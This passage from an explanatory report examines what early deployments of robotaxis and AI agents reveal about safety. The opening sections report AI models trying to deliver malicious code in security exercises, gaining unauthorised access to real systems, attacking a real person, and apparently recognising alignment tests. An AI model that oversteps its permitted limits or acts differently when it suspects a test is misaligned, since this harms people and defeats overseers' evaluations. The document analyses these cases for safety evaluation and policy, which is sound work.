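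Anthropic's newer models did much better in the 100 exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models also raised the possibility much more often that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model stays within the limits people have set. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 percent of runs. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

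If a model suspects a test in every run, the results don't show how it acts when it believes the situation is real, as it usually does in ordinary use. Test results can also overstate the risk. In 89 percent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32 percent attack rate may overstate how often it would attack people it believed were real. In the original incident, Mythos 5 attacked a real person while stating that the person was simulated.

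More realistic tests can reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up that models could not reliably distinguish from real deployment. But AISI's 60 percent figure comes from security exercises in which the model had already failed several times by permitted means, so it does not estimate how often an agent would attack someone while doing office work.

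Anthropic's search for similar incidents shows how hard it is to find and count rare failures. After scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the company announced in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

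The four incidents in 481 million transcripts all occurred in security tests from the same outside partner, in which a configuration mistake had connected the model to the internet. As with storm miles, the risk should be measured against the number of runs in that situation, which must be far smaller than the total.

### Low risk because of limited ability

METR, an organisation that evaluates the dangers of advanced AI, has examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently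 ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it redacted nothing.

A good record that depends on limited ability may not last. A car that can't go faster than walking pace will have very few serious crashes, but that is little help in predicting how it would drive on a freeway. Similarly, when GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack in AISI's exercises, the main reason it gave in its written reasoning was a practical obstacle, not that the attack would be wrong. Its perfect score is therefore weak evidence that it would hold back if attacking were easy. Opus 5.5 also had a perfect score, but it mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. That is better evidence of restraint, as long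 as the written reasoning is reliable and the model wasn't responding to the test.

In November METR published another review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the risk that AI could speed up AI research itself. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

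### The case for gradual release

AI companies often release agents in stages, starting with few users or narrow permissions and widening access as they learn. The main argument for this is that nobody can fully predict what people will ask an agent to do, what they will connect it to or how closely they will watch it. A laboratory test would not have shown that experienced users approve fewer steps and interrupt more often. If models behave differently when a situation looks like a test, that is another reason to study real use.

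Early failures can also prompt fixes while the stakes are still low. After the July incident, AISI stopped allowing internet access by default in its cyber tests, correcting a dangerous practice before anyone was harmed. If developers kept agents away from the public for years, the first users might encounter the same weaknesses in far more capable models. Some supporters of early deployment would add that people and institutions need time to learn how to supervise agents, and can only partly learn this before agents are in use.

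This argument is convincing for failures that are fairly common, quickly noticed and repairable, such as faulty code changes, duplicate invoices or the deletion of a database that has a backup. The main danger with these failures is that a company expands to less careful users before it has measured how many errors those users miss.

### Where a good early record says little

Critics of relying on early records worry about failures too rare to appear in them. A failure that occurs once in 10 million tasks probably won't appear in the first million, but at 100 million tasks a week it would occur about ten times a week. If each failure cost a few hundred dollars, gradual release would still work, because the developer would discover the problem soon after expanding use. But if a single failure could shut down a hospital network or let an attacker copy a dangerous model, the first one would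 already do too much harm.

More use of AI agents doesn't reveal failures whose causes are still absent. If a model can't yet carry out an attack, we learn no more about whether it would attack once it could from a billion tasks than from a million. Similarly, if thieves don't yet have a reason to target the model, more use doesn't show what they would do once they had one.

Experience with earlier models is some evidence about later ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) offers this as one of four arguments that the company's models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered. If several generations of models had no such problem, that is a reason to expect the next to be similar, particularly if it is only slightly more capable. But one limitation the report lists is that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grow.

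Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, is more doubtful. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to say with confidence how large the risk could be even a few months ahead. Her objection applies to staged release too, because a company that expands in small steps still needs some measurement to decide when to stop.

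For this kind of risk, early sites may be more dangerous than later ones, whereas expert users can make ordinary errors look less harmful than they will be later. AI companies are among the earliest and heaviest users of agents. In its report, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from customers' use unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company. A good record among customers therefore leaves out the workplace that may matter most, and METR's reviewers could assess that workplace only from what Anthropic chose to give them.

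## How could first deployments teach more about safety?

First deployments would teach more if companies added a difficult site early, reported how much they operate as well as how often they fail, and published a prediction before entering each new setting. Versions of all three have been tried, mostly in fields other than autonomous machines. Each takes money or time, and much of the benefit goes to later cities rather than to the company that spends it.

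### Choosing sites that resemble later ones

Researchers can usually run field experiments at only a few sites, but they want to learn about many. The political scientists Egami and Lee developed synthetic purposive sampling, which selects sites so that a weighted average of them closely matches each place left out. Researchers compare the places on facts they already know, such as rainfall or income, so they can choose sites before they have any results.

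Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robotaxi company starts in these three cities:

| | Days of snow a year | Days of heavy rain a year | Failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry city | 0 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Wet city | 0 | 45 | 0.3 |
| Snowy city | 60 | 25 | 1.1 |

A fourth city has 15 days of snow and 30 of heavy rain. Weighting the dry city by one quarter, the wet city by one half and the snowy city by one quarter gives exactly those figures. Applying the same weights to the three cities' failure rates predicts 0.45 failures per million miles in the fourth city. If the company had started in three cities without snow, no set of weights could have matched the fourth city's 15 days of snow.

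This prediction assumes that risk rises steadily with the amount of bad weather. If rain that freezes on top of snow is much more dangerous than either alone, 0.45 will be too low.

Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues (2024), in *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem*, propose a simpler rule, which relies only on the most similar early site. It chooses the set S of k sites that minimises:

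Σⱼ min over i in S of c(i, j)

Here j is a later place, i is an early site, and c(i, j) is the largest expected difference between their results. The rule matches each later place to the early site with the smallest c(i, j), then picks the set of early sites with the smallest total. Averaging several sites evens out chance errors, but if places differ a lot, results from a very different site can add more error than they remove. In the example, the fourth city's weather is closest to the wet city's, so this rule predicts 0.3 failures per million miles and does not account for the snow.

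The two methods can select quite different places. Montiel Olea and colleagues took a finished survey experiment on attitudes to high-skilled and low-skilled immigrants in 15 European countries and used each method to pick six of those countries, as if the researchers could have afforded only six. Only Denmark and Switzerland were in both selections.

In *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024) studied where in South Asia to promote mobile banking to migrant workers who send money home. For each possible experiment, they estimated how much the result would improve that decision across hundreds of migration routes. The best sites were fairly typical ones. In their model, experimenting where the programme looked most promising, then assuming it would work as well elsewhere, left people worse off than running no new experiment. Experimenting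 at one randomly chosen site brought almost no benefit.

These estimates come from a model that drew on one earlier experiment in Bangladesh, which had its own site selection problem. According to Montiel Olea and colleagues, the original researchers chose the route because its qualities suggested the programme might have a real effect there.

Typical sites are good for estimating an average benefit, but they can lack the conditions that cause rare failures. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* notes that Egami and Lee's method penalises unusual sites by default. In the example, this could exclude the snowy city, the only source of evidence about snow.

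The same paper proposes that researchers instead name a threat in advance, such as later cities being wetter, and choose sites that limit the worst error it could cause. The paper tested this method on data from a Tennessee school experiment, assuming that the schools in the study were better off than those that would later adopt the policy. The method made smaller errors than existing methods, but it protects only against threats researchers have thought of.

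More sites also cost more. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest adding the cost of each site to the total and stopping when another site would cost more than the improvement is worth. Gechter and colleagues found that each extra site helped less than the one before.

### A difficult site under closer supervision

Companies choose cities for commercial reasons, not to inform regulators elsewhere, and no formula will change that.

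Even researchers can't choose sites freely, because sites can refuse. Most large American education trials rely on volunteers, and *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (2022) reports that the resulting samples over-represent larger, more urban and more disadvantaged districts and schools. Sites refuse often enough that a project described by the Institute of Education Sciences, the US education department's research arm, compared ways of replacing those that do.

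A difficult site also puts more people at risk. If a regulator sent an immature self-driving car into heavy snow to get a representative sample, it would endanger pedestrians there to give other cities better statistics.

A more realistic approach is to let companies launch at easy sites and add one difficult site under tighter supervision. The difficult site could have a small fleet, trained operators and lower speed limits. In the earlier storm example, one mile at the stormy site provided as much evidence about storms as 100 miles at the dry one.

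A safety driver would hide some of the car's failures, so the company would need to record every takeover and use simulation to estimate what the car would have done otherwise. Drivers also have to stay alert, as Uber's crash in Tempe showed, so each car might need two people.

That is affordable on this scale. At an average of 15 mph, the 30,000 miles needed in the storm example would take 2,000 hours of driving, or 4,000 hours of paid work. Waiting for enough storms would probably cost more than the wages.

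Waymo already tests in difficult conditions, such as snow in Detroit, and Singapore included welfare applications in its trial of AI agents. But testing at a difficult site helps other cities only if the operator publishes what happened and how much the system operated there.

### What companies have to report

Robotaxi companies in the United States face federal and state reporting rules. California and New York also have laws on incidents involving the most advanced AI models.

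| Rule | What the company reports | Exposure data? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal order on automated vehicles | Serious crashes within five days, most others monthly | No |
| California's 2026 vehicle rules | Crashes, system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking | Yes, miles driven |
| Arizona's 2021 law on driverless cars | The company's own certification and a plan for dealing with police | No |
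| California's SB 53, on AI | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, on AI, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No |

Researchers can't calculate a crash rate from crash reports without knowing the mileage. IIHS found that Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, had 50 crashes between 2021 and 2024 that a person would probably have reported to the police. That would be one crash per million miles if Cruise's cars had driven 50 million miles, but ten per million if they had driven 5 million. Nobody outside the company can tell which is closer, because Cruise didn't have to publish its mileage.

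Even for Waymo, which publishes its mileage, Teoh and colleagues classified crashes by hand, a method they call "unsustainable" as fleets grow. They want better national data on crashes and miles driven. David Harkey, IIHS's president, said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

In 2026, NHTSA considered adding mileage to its reporting order and decided against it. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning system for finding defects that wasn't designed to compare companies. The agency said that adding mileage would change the programme's focus and burden, and that it could request the figures during an investigation. It also declined to require reports of near misses or more detail about operating conditions. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which will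 give supporters of mileage reporting another chance to argue for it.

The argument that reporting mileage would burden companies is fairly weak for a simple total. NHTSA estimates that companies spend 19,208 hours a year on these reports, at about two hours each. If each of the 67 companies that it expects to report crashes of automated vehicles spent another two hours a month reporting mileage, that would add about 1,600 hours a year, or 8 percent. Separating the miles by city, weather, type of road and software version would take longer, but many companies presumably record most of that already.

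Carmakers have complained about the burden too, but their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, told the government that crash data are of limited use without the number of vehicles or miles driven.

California has gone further. Until recently, companies there had to report how often a human took over during testing, but the California DMV notes that this requirement did not apply to cars operating under deployment permits. The new rules replace those reports with other safety data, which the DMV says include miles driven, system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking. The requirements vary by permit, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

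These reports should reveal some dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. For example, a car that stalls in floodwater could appear as a stranded vehicle. But a single mileage total wouldn't show how often the cars had driven on flooded roads.

Arizona has the longest-running driverless service but requires much less, and the police there record crashes as they would for any other car. The state therefore relies mostly on federal reports and on what companies choose to publish.

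### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but not the dragging. Its staff also met with regulators and played a video, but didn't mention the dragging aloud. The California DMV said it had not seen the part in which the car moved again, while Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly.

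On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it said the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later paid three penalties:

- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission;
- $1.5 million to NHTSA;
- $500,000 in a criminal case, in which it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

These fines were small for a business on which General Motors had spent billions of dollars. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped operating nationwide within days, and General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi service in December 2024. The threat of losing a permit is probably a stronger reason to report honestly than the threat of a fine. The California DMV's December 2025 draft of its new rules kept misrepresentation as a ground for immediate suspension.

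Mileage data would not have revealed the omission, because the crash counts as one crash whether or not the car dragged anyone. A useful record needs accurate descriptions of crashes as well as miles driven. NHTSA seems to have recognised this in its settlement with Cruise, which required the company to report its mileage, software changes and traffic violations. The agency has not asked the same of every company.

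NHTSA has also declined to require independent checks of crash reports, because the checks would delay information it wants quickly. Instead, it compares the reports with police records, news stories and complaints, which works best for crashes that someone outside the company saw.

### Incident laws for AI developers

SB 53 and the RAISE Act have the same gap as the federal crash order. They require large developers to report certain serious incidents, but not how many tasks their models performed, for whom or with what permissions. A rise in reported incidents could therefore simply reflect wider use.

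The laws also set a high threshold for reporting. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. An agent deleting a company's database would not normally qualify. The laws may give officials early notice of a disaster, but they won't show how often agents fail in ordinary work.

A useful exposure report for agents could be short. It might give the number of tasks in each broad kind of work, the share in which the agent could make payments or delete data, and the share that a person approved first. Developers would have to agree on what counts as a task, but even with an imperfect definition, the reports would show changes from quarter to quarter if everyone kept to it.

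### Publishing a prediction first

Before entering a new city, a company could publish the failure rate it expects there and the number of failures that would show the prediction was wrong. It would start with a limited fleet, report the result, and add cars or harder conditions only if the prediction held. Anyone could then see whether results from the early sites had helped predict failures in the new city.

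How much driving this takes depends on how large an error one wants to detect. Suppose a company predicts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's current average. The last two columns in the table show how often the company would reach the stopping point if its prediction were right and if it were wrong.

| True rate | Miles needed | Crashes that stop expansion | If the prediction is right | If it is wrong |
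|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the prediction | 500,000 | 2 | 5 percent | 85 percent |
| Twice the prediction | 15 million | 16 | 5 percent | 85 percent |
| 1.5 times the prediction | 45 million | 40 | 5 percent | 80 percent |

A small fleet is enough to detect quickly that a technology is far more dangerous than expected, but not that it is moderately more dangerous. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, too few to detect a doubling of risk reliably. Measuring the risk of death takes even more driving. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to rule out a rate above one death per 100 million miles.

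California's mileage requirements are far smaller. Under the December 2025 draft, a company that wanted to widen the operating conditions of an existing service had to test for 25,000 miles in the new conditions and update its safety argument. That much testing can catch frequent mistakes, but it can't confirm a prediction about injuries. Even if the company had no injury crashes during the test, it could rule out only a rate above 120 per million miles, more than 30 times Waymo's average human benchmark.

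A company could shorten the wait by predicting more common events, such as hard braking or entering a closed lane. If an event normally happened 20 times per million miles, the company could detect a doubling in about 500,000 miles instead of 15 million. It would also have to show that these events correlate with crashes, because a car could brake hard less often and still hit more people.

Aviation has used this approach for decades. From 1985, American regulators let twin-engine airliners fly routes up to two hours from the nearest suitable airport, and later three hours or more. To qualify for longer distances, an aircraft and engine combination had to show a lower rate of in-flight engine shutdowns. The usual limits were 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours for two hours, 0.02 for three, and 0.01 beyond that.

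This worked partly because airlines counted engine hours as well as shutdowns. It also helped that a twin-engine plane can normally land safely on one engine, so regulators could learn from failures that hurt nobody. However, the limits were fixed standards rather than predictions by the airlines.

No robotaxi company seems to have made expansion depend on a published prediction. Jang's forecasts for three new cities come close, but Jang is an outside researcher and the forecast ranges are very wide. Utah's AI prescribing pilots also expand in stages, but they require a certain level of agreement between the AI and physicians rather than a forecast.

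Trials of AI agents could produce enough evidence much faster. Suppose a developer predicts that an accounts office will miss an agent's errors in 0.5 percent of tasks. If the prediction is right, independent reviewers would expect to find about ten uncaught errors in 2,000 tasks. That sample is large enough to detect a doubling of the predicted rate about as reliably as in the table. A busy office might complete that many tasks in a week. The main expense would be paying reviewers to check them properly.

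Companies could cheat by predicting a high failure rate that they were sure to beat. Regulators would therefore also need to require the predicted rate to be acceptable, for example well below the human benchmark.

### Costs, secrets and delay

The first companies to deploy would pay for evidence that their competitors could use free of charge. Governments could share the cost, as the UK did when it paid for about half of the M-Pesa pilot, or give companies something in return. California's new rules for driverless trucks offer a small reward of this kind. Companies can count test miles from other states towards a permit, but only if they supply equivalent safety data for them, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. That gives companies a reason to keep good records in those states and share them.

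Companies also want to protect trade secrets, since rivals could use detailed mileage to learn which neighbourhoods have the most customers. That is a fair reason to publish only citywide totals, a few months late, but Waymo already publishes mileage for five cities and has kept growing.

Secrecy about the failures themselves is harder to justify. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* notes that companies may keep three parts of a federal crash report confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operating conditions, and the description of the crash. Another city would especially want these details, but NHTSA says the law prevents it from giving confidential information even to state governments. When these details are kept confidential, outsiders can't check what officials have learned. The same is true of the UK sandbox,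 which doesn't name the firms it rejects.

Delay may be the most serious drawback. By a rough estimate, each Waymo car was driving about 55,000 miles a year in early 2026. At that rate, a fleet of 100 would need nearly three years to cover 15 million miles. If robotaxis replaced human driving mile for mile and Waymo's average results carried over, every 10 million robotaxi miles delayed would mean about 31 more injury crashes. Delaying medical drones could also lead to more deaths, since deaths fell at some of the Rwandan hospitals they served.

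Restricting cars only in uncertain conditions would reduce that drawback. A company with a long record on dry streets could add cars quickly in dry weather, while keeping them off the roads in storms or using trained operators until its prediction for storms had proved accurate. In the storm example, this would restrict only 1 percent of the miles at the second site but cover most of the failures. The company would need to recognise a storm before its cars were in one, which Waymo's first flood update did not always do.
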